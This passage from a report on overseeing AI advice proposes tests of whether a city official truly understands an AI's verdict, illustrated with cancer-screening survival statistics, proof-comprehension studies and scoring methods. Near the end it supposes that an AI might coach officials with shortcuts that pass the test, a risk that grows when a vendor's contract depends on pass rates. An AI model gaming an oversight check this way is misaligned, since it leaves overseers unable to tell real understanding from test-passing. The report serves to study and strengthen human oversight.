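| Keep a screening decision in force for ten years | No | New treatments could reverse it |
| Choose between screening and more nurses | No | The answer depends partly on what the city values |

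The official doesn't have to do all the work on screening herself. A clerk can check the ages at diagnosis and death against the records, and an epidemiologist can confirm that the AI's method is sound. But she still has to know which figure answers the city's question and what would change the answer.

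## How could a test be built for a verdict in an unfamiliar field?

A tester could give the official a few cases that the AI never discussed, to find out whether she knows which figure answers the city's question and what would change the answer. There is no established test of this kind for AI verdicts, so the design below is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts, but not together and not on overseers.

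| Part of the test | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Questions about one argument a person has just read | Good for mathematical proofs, with students |
| New cases where the reason applies | Good, though people often fail cases they could solve with a hint |
| Cases where the reason doesn't apply | Some, from puzzles and mathematics |
| Wrong options based on known misconceptions | Good in physics; for screening, a survey of doctors supports one option |
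| Quick ways to find misconceptions in a new field | A careful study in logic and one team's experience in cybersecurity |
| Misconceptions suggested by a language model | Experts have found them plausible |
| The whole test, used on overseers | None |

### Tests of a single proof

The makers of a concept inventory can spend years on it because it covers a few ideas that thousands of students meet in the same course, but a verdict is a single argument that somebody may have to accept or reject within a week. The closest existing model for a test on a verdict is one that checks whether students understand a single mathematical proof they have just read.

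*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) sets out what such a test can cover. The table lists seven kinds of question from the University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), each with an invented counterpart for the screening verdict. The first three kinds concern single statements, and the other four concern the argument as a whole.

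| Kind of question | Counterpart for the screening verdict |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does "five-year survival" count? |
| Logical status of statements | Does the AI say that screening fails, or that this figure can't show that it works? |
| Justification of claims | Why does earlier diagnosis raise survival? |
| Summary of the main ideas | What is the argument in one sentence? |
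| Division into parts | Which part depends on the age at diagnosis, and which on the age at death? |
| Transfer to another context | Does the objection apply to a dementia test? |
| Illustration with an example | How does the figure change for one patient who dies at 70? |

The official could answer several of these by copying from the AI's advice. Transfer questions are harder to answer that way, and research on proofs shows what good ones look like. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) gave each of 300 mathematics students at leading American universities one of two proofs to read, then asked them questions.

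One proof shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Suppose somebody claims that 3, 7 and 11 are the only ones. Multiplying together all the listed primes except 3, then multiplying by 4 and adding 3, gives 4 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 311, which also leaves a remainder of 3. No prime on the list divides 311. A product of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1, so 311 must have a prime factor that leaves a remainder of 3 and is missing from the list. (311 is itself prime.) The same steps work for any list.

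The students then had to adapt the method to primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6. The correct answer is to multiply together all the listed primes except 5, then multiply by 6 and add 5. About 41 per cent got it right, but a student could find this answer just by replacing 4 with 6 and 3 with 5. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They suggest asking why the chosen number works, or offering a number that doesn't work and asking why the proof would fail.

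Leaving 5 in the product would be a bad choice. If the list is 5 and 11, this gives 6 × 5 × 11 + 5 = 335, which is 5 × 67. Its only prime factor of the right kind is 5, which was already on the list, so the method produces no new prime of that kind. Someone who only swaps numbers can't explain why the method fails here.

The other proof shows that the equation *x*³ + 5*x* = 3*x*² + sin *x* has no solution except zero. If the difference between the two sides were zero at two points, its slope would have to be zero somewhere between them, but the slope is always positive. Students had to say why the same method can't prove that *x* = sin *x* has no solution except zero. About 56 per cent chose the correct answer, that the slope of *x* − sin *x* is sometimes zero.

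This is a good contrast case because the equation *x* = sin *x* has no other solution. The proof fails although its conclusion is true, just as a survival figure can fail to show that screening saves lives even when it does.

Students rated their understanding higher than their answers justified. About three-quarters of those who read the equation proof said they understood it fully, as did half of those who read the primes proof. Some students had read versions that began with a summary of the main ideas. For the equation proof, these students were better at recognising a good summary afterwards (76 per cent against 63) but did no better on the transfer question. Similarly, a clearly organised verdict from an AI might help an official to summarise it but not to use it.

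Fuller and colleagues also interviewed students, taking the proof away before asking questions. When the interviewer gave the proof back and invited them to change their answers, the students usually didn't. So a tester could probably let the official keep the AI's advice in front of her, at least for questions the advice doesn't answer directly.

The same group later received US government funding to turn the model into short multiple-choice tests for three proofs. Under the plan, published on the grants database Grantome, the researchers would first ask students open questions in interviews and use the answers to write a large set of multiple-choice items. They would then give these to a larger group and drop items that largely duplicated others. Finally, some students would take both the open and short versions, to check that the short one measured their understanding accurately. The team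 had its three tests by 2017, and AAAS's *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level*, a summary of the team's next project, describes them as valid and reliable.

A city can't run all three stages for every verdict, but it may still learn something from a rougher version. An Edinburgh lecturer used the model to write multiple-choice questions for a third-year course, and the average score of about 75 per cent suggests the questions weren't trivial.

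Proof tests use correct proofs, so a student who follows one has understood something true. An overseer can't assume that an AI's argument is correct, and could follow a bad one perfectly and pass a test built around it. Somebody therefore has to check the AI's reason before writing any cases.

### The reason and where it stops applying

The tester starts by writing the reason in one sentence without technical terms. For the screening verdict it could be: "Doctors count survival from diagnosis, so finding a disease earlier improves the figure even if nobody lives longer." The next step is to list what must be true for the objection to apply:

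- The figure starts counting when somebody detects the problem.
- The programme makes detection earlier.
- Somebody is using the figure to show that people live longer.

Changing any of these produces a contrast case. A count of deaths among everyone invited for screening doesn't start at diagnosis. A new drug for people who already have cancer doesn't make their diagnosis earlier. And a dementia charity that wants families to have more time to plan may be hoping for a longer period between diagnosis and death.

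The list also makes clear that the reason doesn't prove that screening fails. In the original example, only the ages at death showed that.

Writing the list may reveal that the AI left something out. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which doctors diagnose 1,000 people because of symptoms, and 400 are alive five years later, so survival is 40 per cent. Screening then adds 2,000 people with harmless cancers, all of whom are alive after five years. Now 2,400 of 3,000 patients are alive, so survival is 80 per cent, but the same 600 people have died.

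An official who has read only about lead time may not think of overdiagnosis. If she doesn't, it would be unfair to conclude that she misunderstood the AI, because the AI never told her about it. The tester should either ask the AI for a fuller reason or leave overdiagnosis out of the test.

### Four cases

The table gives a near case, a far case and two contrast cases. For each, the official can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell from this".

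| Case | What the official reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Since a region began screening for cancer X, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis has risen from 40 to 75 per cent. Has screening prevented deaths? | Can't tell |
| Far | A factory has replaced the alarms on its machines. Machines used to run for 20 hours between the alarm and a breakdown, and now they run for 60. Do the new alarms make machines last longer? | Can't tell |
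| Screening trial | Researchers choose 100,000 people at random and invite them for screening for cancer Y. They don't invite another 100,000. After ten years, 3 in every 1,000 invited people have died of it, and 5 in every 1,000 of the others. Equal numbers have died of other causes. Has screening prevented deaths? | Yes |
| Drug trial | Researchers give 2,000 patients with cancer Z either an old drug or a new one, chosen at random. After five years, 55 per cent of those on the old drug are alive, and 70 per cent of those on the new one. Does the new drug help patients live longer? | Yes |

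The cancers have letters instead of names because people may already have opinions about screening for a particular one. Wegwarth and colleagues did the same in their survey, which used real figures for prostate cancer under the names "X" and "Z".

Real events offer more near cases. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* describes how Rudy Giuliani, campaigning for the US presidency in 2007, put his chance of surviving prostate cancer at 82 per cent in the United States but only 44 per cent in England, and blamed "socialized medicine". The United States had a screening programme for the disease and Britain didn't. This case compares two countries instead of two periods, so the official has to notice for herself that one of them was finding the cancer earlier. In another case, England's health service set a target of 55,000 more people a year surviving at least five years after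 a cancer diagnosis. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* criticises this target because earlier diagnosis alone could help meet it.

The far case leaves out the fact that the new alarms go off sooner, because the official has to work that out. It may still be too easy, since most people know that an alarm doesn't repair a machine and might pass without having read anything about screening. Trying the case on a few people who haven't seen the AI's advice would show whether it is worth keeping.

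The screening trial includes deaths from other causes because experts disagree about which deaths to count. Michael Bretthauer and colleagues counted deaths from all causes, partly because harm from screening could cancel out its benefit, and concluded that common cancer screenings don't save lives, with one possible exception. *About cancer screenings and saving lives*, a response to their analysis, objects to making deaths from all causes the standard. In the case above, 300 people invited to screening and 500 people not invited died of the cancer, and deaths from other causes were equal. Either way of counting gives 200 fewer deaths in the invited group, so experts on both sides could accept the same answer.

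The drug trial tests whether people have wrongly concluded that survival figures always mislead. Both groups of patients already had a diagnosis when the researchers divided them, so the new drug can't have made the diagnosis earlier. Wegwarth and colleagues point out that survival in such a trial is the reverse of mortality, so if 30 per cent have died, 70 per cent have survived.

### Wrong answers that people really give

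Wegwarth and colleagues asked 412 American primary care physicians, whose job includes advising patients about screening, what proves that a screening test saves lives. Eighty-one per cent correctly said that lower death rates in a randomised trial prove it, but 76 per cent wrongly said the same of better five-year survival.

These two percentages add up to 157, so at least 57 per cent of the physicians accepted both kinds of evidence. Only 22 per cent correctly said that survival doesn't prove it, so at most 22 per cent answered both questions correctly. The share could be as low as 3 per cent, and the published totals don't show the exact figure. A tester should therefore record each person's combination of answers.

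The physicians also considered two imaginary tests. One raised five-year survival from 68 to 99 per cent, and 69 per cent of the physicians would definitely have recommended it. The other reduced deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and only 23 per cent would definitely have recommended it. Some of the rest may have understood the evidence but thought the benefit too small. The screening trial above therefore has a larger difference, and the official has to judge whether deaths fell, not decide whether to pay for the programme.

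Among physicians who thought the test with better survival saved lives, nearly half estimated that it would prevent 300 to 310 deaths per 1,000 people screened. They had apparently subtracted one survival rate, 68 per cent, from the other, 99 per cent. But survival rates cover only people who are diagnosed, and most people screened never receive a diagnosis. In the trial from which the researchers took their death rates, screening prevented about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 people over five years.

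The same subtraction makes a tempting wrong option for the near case. After the official has answered yes, no or can't tell, the tester could show her these reasons and ask which is closest to hers:

| Reason | What it suggests | Evidence that people think this |
|---|---|---|
| About 35 fewer people in every 100 now die of the cancer | She thinks higher survival means fewer deaths | Strong, from physicians |
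| Finding cancer early never prevents deaths | She has concluded that screening never works | None yet |
| Five years is too short, but ten-year survival would settle it | She thinks the problem is the length of the wait | None yet |
| The five years may now begin earlier in the disease | She understands, or remembers the AI's reason | (Correct) |

The second reason is a guess about what happens when people take the AI's warning too far. In the survey, 14 per cent of physicians said that lower mortality in a randomised trial doesn't prove that screening saves lives, but nobody established why they said so. The third reason is also a guess. Ten-year survival is measured from diagnosis too, so it has the same fault. The tester should replace any of these reasons that nobody chooses in a trial run.

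The next table gives invented predictions of how four kinds of people would answer. The row for someone who only recites the reason is the least certain, because that person's answers depend on which words look familiar.

| | Near | Far | Screening trial | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only recites the AI's reason | Can't tell (right) | Yes | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Thinks higher survival means fewer deaths | Yes | Probably yes | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |
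| Thinks screening never works | No | Could be any answer | No | Yes (right) |
| Understands | Can't tell (right) | Can't tell (right) | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |

Someone who thinks that higher survival means fewer deaths gets half the cases right, and so does someone who answers "can't tell" every time, but they get opposite halves wrong. The first person needs to hear again why higher survival may not mean fewer deaths, and the second needs to see when that reason doesn't apply.

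Just repeating the explanation may not help either of them. Wegwarth and colleagues showed the 412 physicians a short note explaining that better survival doesn't prove that screening saves lives. Although 76 per cent called the note helpful, 29 per cent said it made them more likely to recommend the test that had only raised survival, and 21 per cent said it made them less likely.

The survey dates from 2010 and 2011 and covered physicians, not city officials. People without medical training are unlikely to do much better, but they may make different mistakes. The officials will also have read the AI's advice first, which could cause misunderstandings that a survey of doctors would not find.

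### Finding misconceptions nobody has studied

Researchers have studied survival figures for decades, but there will be no such research for most AI verdicts, so the tester will have to find the common mistakes without it.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) did this for linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time. Engineers use it to check software and plan the actions of robots. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a research talk and hardly anyone noticed.

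In the first round, 90 students used Quizius, a program in which people answer each other's questions. An instructor supplied the first few questions, which asked for translations from the logic into English or the reverse. Each student answered up to ten questions and then had to add a new one. Quizius shows a question more often if people have disagreed about it, but it also shows new ones. The students produced 177 questions and 1,787 answers.

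One researcher sorted the wrong answers to the most productive questions into 15 suspected misconceptions. The team then tested for these in 57 other students and 29 researchers, and finally listened to 11 students reason aloud. Some of the 15 weren't confirmed. For example, a few students in the first round seemed to think a statement about the next moment covered several moments, but hardly anyone made that mistake again.

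Others did hold up. In this logic, "red until blue" means that the red light stays on until the blue one comes on, and that the blue one does eventually come on. About half the students in the second round missed the extra condition and thought red could stay on forever. Two of the researchers made the same mistake, although each saw only some of the questions.

"Until" and "survival" are everyday words with narrower technical meanings. A tester who knows little about a field could start by looking for such words in the AI's verdict and asking several people what each one means.

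Beginners can also help write the test. Four of the ten translation questions in the final version came from students. Experts often can't remember what confused them as beginners, so they may never think of the questions that would reveal that confusion. In the second round, Greenman and colleagues also invited students to suggest a wrong answer that another learner might give, which is an easy way to collect distractors.

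The researchers' wording caused some of the wrong answers. When a question said that a light "will turn on", some students reasonably took this to mean that it must be off first. Such misreadings affected 18 of 285 answers in the second round but only one of 113 in the next two rounds, after the team reworded the questions. Having people reason aloud helps to separate these misreadings from real misconceptions.

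#### How many people does it take?

For the screening verdict, the tester could ask colleagues from other departments to read the AI's advice and answer the cases in their own words. Each could then write a case for the next person.

A small group would be enough to reveal the common mistakes. If a share *p* of people hold a misconception and everyone who holds it reveals it, the chance that none of *n* people reveals it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

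| Share who hold the misconception | Chance of missing it with 10 people | With 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Less than 0.1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |

Ten people would almost certainly reveal a mistake as common as the physicians' belief about survival. Even 30 people would often fail to reveal a mistake that only 1 person in 20 makes. The real chances of missing a mistake are higher, because people don't always reveal what they think.

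*Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (Sherman, Herman and colleagues, 2020) describes a slower approach. The team began in 2014, expecting that 25 multiple-choice questions would not be hard to write. Six years later they had two draft tests of 25 questions each and were still validating them. They had consulted 36 experts about what to cover and held 26 one-hour interviews to find out how students reasoned. The interviews were valuable but took a lot of work to analyse. For anyone who only needs distractors (the wrong options in a multiple-choice question), the team now strongly recommends asking people the questions without options and collecting their wrong answers, using strangers online if necessary.

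The interviews also showed that students' misconceptions about cybersecurity fell into four kinds. Applied to screening, these suggest mistakes to look for:

| Kind | Possible example about screening |
|---|---|
| Applying an idea too widely | Figures about screening always mislead |
| Confusing two concepts | If survival rises, mortality must have fallen |
| Bias | Finding a disease early is always good |
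| Wrong assumption | Every cancer that screening finds would have killed the patient |

The examples are only guesses until somebody gives them as an answer.

#### Suggestions from a language model

A language model can produce such guesses in seconds. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) used data from 3,802 enrolments in five online courses for medical students. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each question on the topics that students found hard, along with the most common wrong answer and a transcript of the lecture. The model then suggested what the students might have misunderstood. Using it for all five courses cost about one dollar.

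Experts who co-wrote the study rated the suggestions for two of the courses as excellent. They judged whether a student might reasonably think this way, not whether any student did. The model had a large advantage over someone starting from nothing, because it already had data on which wrong answer students chose most often. A tester with a new verdict would have to collect some answers before using this method.

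The conversation between an official and the AI might supply some of that information. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for misconceptions in conversations between students and tutors. One language model proposes misconceptions, the system keeps those that best match the conversation, and another model ranks them. This worked better than the simpler methods tested, and models with extra training for the task could outperform larger commercial ones. An official who asks an AI "So the programme isn't saving anyone?" may also be revealing a misunderstanding. But the extra training requires examples, which an obscure field may not have.

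The easiest sensible procedure is probably to have a model suggest 10 or 20 mistakes, ask a few dozen people open questions, and keep only the mistakes that at least one of them makes. People should answer before seeing the model's list, so that it doesn't influence their answers.

### Who knows the right answers?

In a small field, only two or three people may be able to say which answers are right, and they may be busy or disagree. Sherman and colleagues had trouble even in cybersecurity, which has many experts. They started with 36 experts and kept about 20 to the end of each survey. They also found it hard to write questions with exactly one best answer, because the best answer depends on details such as what an attacker can do.

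One of their scenarios shows the difficulty. Bob gets an email that appears to come from his manager, Alice, who is travelling. It says the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications of a new product. Some students said he should just email them, which is a clear mistake because somebody else may have sent the message. What he should do instead is less clear. Phoning Alice is sensible if he already has her number, but not if he takes it from the email. The writer has to add such details until experts agree on one answer.

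Invented cases need fewer experts, because the writer decides the facts. Nobody has to know about factory machines to see that the time between an alarm and a breakdown depends partly on when the alarm goes off. For the screening verdict, a statistician who has never studied this cancer could confirm the answers to all four cases. An expert on the cancer, who is harder to find, then only has to confirm that the AI's reason is sound and that the list of conditions is complete.

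In some fields, a computer can do part of the marking. Greenman and colleagues used a program to check many of the students' formulas, testing whether each meant the same as the correct one. People still had to identify the mistakes in the wrong ones.

In other fields, the answer is already known from past cases. In the Mayo Lung Project (1971–1983), researchers randomly assigned 9,211 male smokers either to frequent chest X-rays and sputum tests or to usual care, which included advice to have the same tests once a year. According to *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, patients in the group with frequent tests lived longer after a diagnosis of lung cancer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in deaths from the disease, even after 20 years. A tester could give the official only the survival result, ask what it shows, and then use the result on deaths to explain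 the answer.

The AI that produced the verdict should not be the only source of answers to the new cases. If its reason is wrong, its answers will probably be wrong in the same way, and an official who has learned the mistake will get full marks. Another AI might help find such errors, but it may have learned the same mistake from similar data. An AI can draft cases and suggest answers, as long as someone else can check them.

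### Verdicts with too few cases to test

The screening verdict is easy to test because its reason applies to many other situations, but some reasons apply to only one. Suppose an AI advises the city not to sign a contract because clause 14 contradicts clause 3. No other contract has the same two clauses, so the tester can only change this one. The tester could ask the official whether the problem would remain if clause 3 covered only staff hired after 2020. Her answer would show whether she knows why the clauses conflict, but it would show little about how she would judge another contract.

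Other verdicts depend on too many considerations to state in a single sentence. An AI might rank 12 sites for a new clinic by weighing 40 facts about each. The tester could ask the official which change would put a different site at the top, but she might then be learning to predict the AI's ranking without knowing whether it is good. It would be more useful to test her on the two or three considerations that matter most, if the AI can identify them correctly.

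Nobody can yet state the main ideas of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody can write a test case that uses them. If the city must choose between screening and more nurses, the tester can test whether the official understands the likely effects of each, but can't mark her final choice as right or wrong.

It is worth trying to write one contrast case before a whole test. If nobody can describe a situation in which the AI's reason would fail, the reason may be too vague to test, or the test writers may not understand it well enough. The city can still have someone check the facts, and it can ask the official what the terms mean and how each claim follows from the last.

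When a reason applies widely, the city doesn't have to build a new test for each verdict. AIs will probably object to many other survival figures, and the city could group its cases by the reason they test so that it can reuse them. An official who has already seen those cases would need new ones.

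## How should the test be scored, and what could spoil it?

A city could use new cases to decide whether an official understands a verdict well enough to sign for it, or to test whether one way of presenting verdicts helps officials understand them better than another. These two uses need different scoring. An official who learned about lead-time bias at university should pass the first test even if the AI taught her nothing. But when comparing presentations, her success wouldn't be evidence for either one, and the researcher would have to subtract what she already knew.

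### Judging one official

Suppose that a reciter, someone who has only recall, answers 35 per cent of new items correctly, and someone who understands answers 85 per cent correctly. These rates are assumptions. If each answer is independent of the others, the chance of getting at least four out of five items right is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

where *p* is the chance of getting one item right. That comes to 5 per cent for a reciter and 84 per cent for someone who understands. The table gives the results for other tests.

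| Items | Pass mark | Reciters who pass | People who understand and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 24% | 97% |
| 5 | 4 | 5% | 84% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 44% |
| 10 | 6 | 9% | 99% |
| 10 | 7 | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.5% | 82% |

Raising the pass mark fails more people who are only reciting, but also more people who understand. Changing the test from five items with a pass mark of four to ten items with a pass mark of seven reduces both kinds of mistake, but requires writing five more items.

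A pass mark also treats four right answers the same as five. The tester can learn more by updating the odds that the official understands, which is how Rudner (2009), in *Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory*, proposes to sort people into groups. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.35, or about 2.4, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. If the odds start out even, four right answers and one wrong one give

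(0.85/0.35)⁴ × (0.15/0.65) ≈ 8,

so the odds are about 8 to 1 that she understands. With five right answers they would be 84 to 1, and with three they would be slightly against her.

The starting odds matter as much as the answers. If only one official in five understands verdicts like this one, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same five answers raise them only to 2 to 1. In Rudner's example, someone gets two out of three items right, which is about twice as likely for a person who has mastered the subject as for one who hasn't. But only 20 per cent of people in the example have mastered it, so the odds are still nearly 2 to 1 that she hasn't.

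The odds needed to pass an official depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose wrongly passing an official is ten times as bad as wrongly sending her back for another briefing. Of nine officials with 8 to 1 odds of understanding, about eight understand and one doesn't. If each official wrongly sent back counts as 1 unit of harm, passing all nine does 10 units and sending them all back does 8, so the city should send them back. It should pass officials only when the odds are better than 10 to 1.

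With a limit like that, the tester can stop early, passing someone after three right answers in a row (odds of 14 to 1) or failing her after two wrong ones in a row (about 1 to 19). Rudner tried a similar rule on simulated test takers, giving each at most 15 items and sorting them into four levels. The rule was able to classify 75 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of those classifications were right.

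The calculation can also use different rates for each item. Reciters usually get a near case right, so a right answer is weak evidence of understanding. If 90 per cent of reciters and 95 per cent of people who understand get it right, a right answer multiplies the odds of understanding by only 1.06. A test with four near cases and one contrast case would therefore be much weaker than the table suggests.

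Rudner thinks a very small pilot can supply the rates, but the tester must already know which people in the pilot understand. A city could estimate the upper rate from a few epidemiologists and the lower rate from people who have read the AI's verdict without its reasons. Both estimates are approximate, because epidemiologists know more than an official needs to and people who never saw the reasons can't recite them. An error in the rates can matter a lot. If reciters really get half the items right, 19 per cent of them will pass with four out of five, and the official's odds fall from 8:1 to 2.5:1.

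#### Items that share a misconception

All these figures assume that, among reciters and among people who understand, getting one item right doesn't make a person more likely to get another right. This assumption fails when one misconception leads to the right answer on several items. An official who believes that survival figures always mislead will correctly flag four misleading survival figures about four different cancers without understanding the problem. Her fourth right answer adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

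Suppose the official with four right answers and one wrong got her four right answers on two pairs of items, and the items in each pair are so alike that anyone who gets one right also gets the other right. Her answers then count as only two right and one wrong, and the odds are just 1.4 to 1.

Even careful test makers write linked items. Half of the 30 items in the revised Force Concept Inventory belong to linked blocks, according to the list in Wells and colleagues, and Stewart and colleagues found further groups of items with very similar solutions. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, warn that ignoring such clusters can seriously bias estimates of a test's reliability.

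Rudner replies that strong dependence may inflate the odds but have little effect on which group a person is put in. He bases this on research into programs that classify texts. It holds in the example, since 1.4 to 1 still favours the official, but a city that required 5 to 1 would pass her by mistake if it used the inflated odds. The easiest remedy is to count each cluster of similar items as one item and to vary the right answers and the tempting mistakes.

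### Comparing two ways of presenting a verdict

Suppose a city wants to know whether the AI's reasons give officials any understanding. It randomly assigns officials to read either the verdict with its reasons or the verdict alone. Everyone answers some new cases before reading and different ones afterwards. The scores in the table are invented.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reasons | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
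| Bare verdict | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

These officials answered 55 per cent of the cases correctly before seeing the reasons and 70 per cent afterwards, a gain of 15 points. The other group gained 10 points without seeing any reasons, perhaps because the first test made people think about survival figures or because the later cases were easier. Only the remaining 5 points can be due to the reasons. Someone who compared only the final scores would have put the effect at 10 points, because these officials were already 5 points ahead on the first test.

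Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but two or three former statisticians can easily end up in the same small group. Subtracting the earlier scores helps correct this imbalance, but it doesn't help much if officials choose whether to read the reasons, since the curious ones may also learn faster. Trattner recommends swapping the two sets of cases between people where possible, so that a rise in scores can't be due to everyone getting the easier set second.

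Few cities have enough officials for such a comparison. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a short test, the experiment would need about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. A company that sells the AI to hundreds of cities could run the experiment, and so could a university.

#### What practice leaves behind and what the AI adds

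Trattner defines two measures for experiments with AI systems that help people judge claims. The *Epistemic Transfer Effect* (ETE) is the difference that one kind of practice, compared with another, makes to how accurately people later judge new claims without the AI. Leaving out some of Trattner's notation,

ETE(*c*, *k*) = average of [*later accuracy after practice c* − *later accuracy after practice k*].

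Nobody can do both kinds of practice first, so researchers randomly assign each person to one kind and compare the group averages. Both groups need the same sort of claims, the same delay (Trattner suggests a week or two) and the same access to other resources, such as ordinary web search.

The *Tool-Removal Cost* (TRC) is the difference that having the AI makes straight after practice:

TRC(*c*) = average of [*accuracy now with the AI* − *accuracy now without it*], after practice *c*.

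Here the test has to randomize when people have the AI, which Trattner's own two-wave study didn't do. The name TRC is a little misleading, as Trattner concedes, because a high TRC doesn't mean people have lost any skill. It may only mean that the AI is good.

In Trattner's invented example, people practise judging claims with an AI, practise without one, or do no extra practice. The TRC after AI practice is 20 points, as it would be if people were right 90 per cent of the time with the AI and 70 per cent without it. The later results are as follows.

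| Practice | Later accuracy without AI | ETE of AI practice against this group |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 70% | |
| Without AI | 70% | 70 − 70 = 0 points |
| None | 60% | 70 − 60 = +10 points |

People who practise with the AI are more accurate while they have it than people who practise alone, but they do no better afterwards. Trattner calls this "verification on loan". They did gain something compared with people who had no practice, and a researcher who had left out that third group might have concluded that people learned nothing from the AI. Researchers also need evidence that an ETE is zero, because a study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Trattner asks them to decide beforehand the largest gap they would ignore, then check that the whole range of plausible values falls within it.

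For the city, practice *c* would be reading the verdict with its reasons and *k* would be reading the bare verdict. If the second test in the invented comparison came a week or two later, the ETE would be about 5 points. The TRC is less useful here because an official with access to the AI can copy its answers, so the score would mostly measure the AI.

### Leaks, help and coaching

Officials who work together will talk about the test. If a reciter has heard the answers to two of the five items, she needs only two of the other three to pass, and her chance of passing rises from 5 to 28 per cent. The tester can write new items for each sitting, but that takes an expert's time, and nobody knows how hard the new items are until some people have tried them. Changing only the names and numbers is quicker, but someone who has heard that the answer to "the one about the region" is "can't tell" can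 still answer it without understanding it.

Help from an AI during the test is harder to limit, since chatbots can already beat most students on an inventory they have never seen. The obvious countermeasure is to hold the test in a supervised room without an AI. This takes a supervisor's time and loses some goodwill, and it may be impractical for officials who work from home. Trattner asks researchers who test people remotely to record how they checked for outside help and what those checks could have missed. The rules should also list what is allowed. Officials could keep a calculator, the patients' records and the AI's original advice, because they will have them when they make real decisions. Trattner advises against taking an AI away during a real, high-stakes decision, so the test should use past or invented cases.

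An AI could also coach the official before the test. Coaching is hard to tell from teaching, because a good teacher would also go through new examples. It becomes a problem when the AI gives her a shortcut that works on the test and fails elsewhere. The four screening cases in the previous section have such a shortcut: "If researchers chose the groups at random, answer yes. Otherwise, answer can't tell." This rule gives the right answer in every case, including the one about the factory alarms, even if she has never heard of lead time.

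Adding a case from the Mayo Lung Project, which assigned people at random, would expose the shortcut. In that trial, the screened patients survived longer after diagnosis. An official shown only that result and asked whether screening prevented deaths would answer "yes" by using the shortcut. The right answer is "can't tell", because even in a randomised trial, earlier diagnosis can lengthen survival after diagnosis even if it prevents no deaths.

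A tester can look for shortcuts by trying to pass the test with a rule that leaves out the reason. If the official has talked to the AI at length, the tester could also read the conversation and write a case where any rule found there gives the wrong answer. That might take half a day for each official, and some officials would object to a colleague reading their questions. The tester should also hide the test items from the AI, especially if a company's contract depends on how many officials pass, because the company would then gain from an AI that prepares people for the test.

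### Items written by an AI

New items are expensive, so test makers may be tempted to have an AI write them. Research from 2026 suggests that AIs can write usable items, but that people have trouble telling good items from bad ones by reading them.

The clearest evidence comes from a Singapore study, *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 73 doctors 30 items written by teachers and 30 that ChatGPT-5.1 drafted and teachers edited, without telling the doctors which were which. They then measured each item's *discrimination*, the correlation between getting the item right and doing well on the rest of the test.

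| | AI drafts, edited | Written by teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 19.1 of 30 | 21.1 of 30 |
| Reliability | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Average discrimination | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Items that better doctors were more likely to get wrong | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The AI's items were at least as hard as the teachers' but worse at identifying the better doctors, though that difference could be due to chance, and the teachers' items weren't very good either. A test would need about 116 items like the AI's, or 48 like the teachers', to reach a reliability of 0.70. Yet the doctors rated both kinds equally clear and relevant.

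In a Swiss exam for gynaecologists, the problem was wrong options that few candidates chose. *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers approved 23 of 90 drafts from GPT-4o, an older model, compared with 15 of 25 written by experts. The exam used 12 of the AI's items, which separated stronger from weaker candidates as well as the other items did. But candidates got 85 per cent of the AI's items right, against 74 per cent of the experts' new ones. Among the more advanced candidates, every wrong option was chosen by fewer than 5 per cent in 6 of 11 AI items, compared with 2 of the experts' 11 new items. Examiners can still use such items to find out who knows the answer, but not what the other candidates believe.

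Other results are mixed. In a paediatrics exam taken by 159 students, 56 per cent of the AI-written items and 26 per cent of the human-written ones fell below the usual standard for discrimination (*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 2026). *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026) found hardly any difference between 15 items from a model adapted to the course and 14 from the course's teachers, though neither set discriminated well.

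*The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 earlier studies, is more favourable but relies largely on opinion. It found that reviewers rated items from ChatGPT 4 about as highly as human ones. Riehm, Nanji and colleagues had very low certainty in this result, and only five of the studies compared AI items with human ones. The Singapore results also show why ratings aren't enough.

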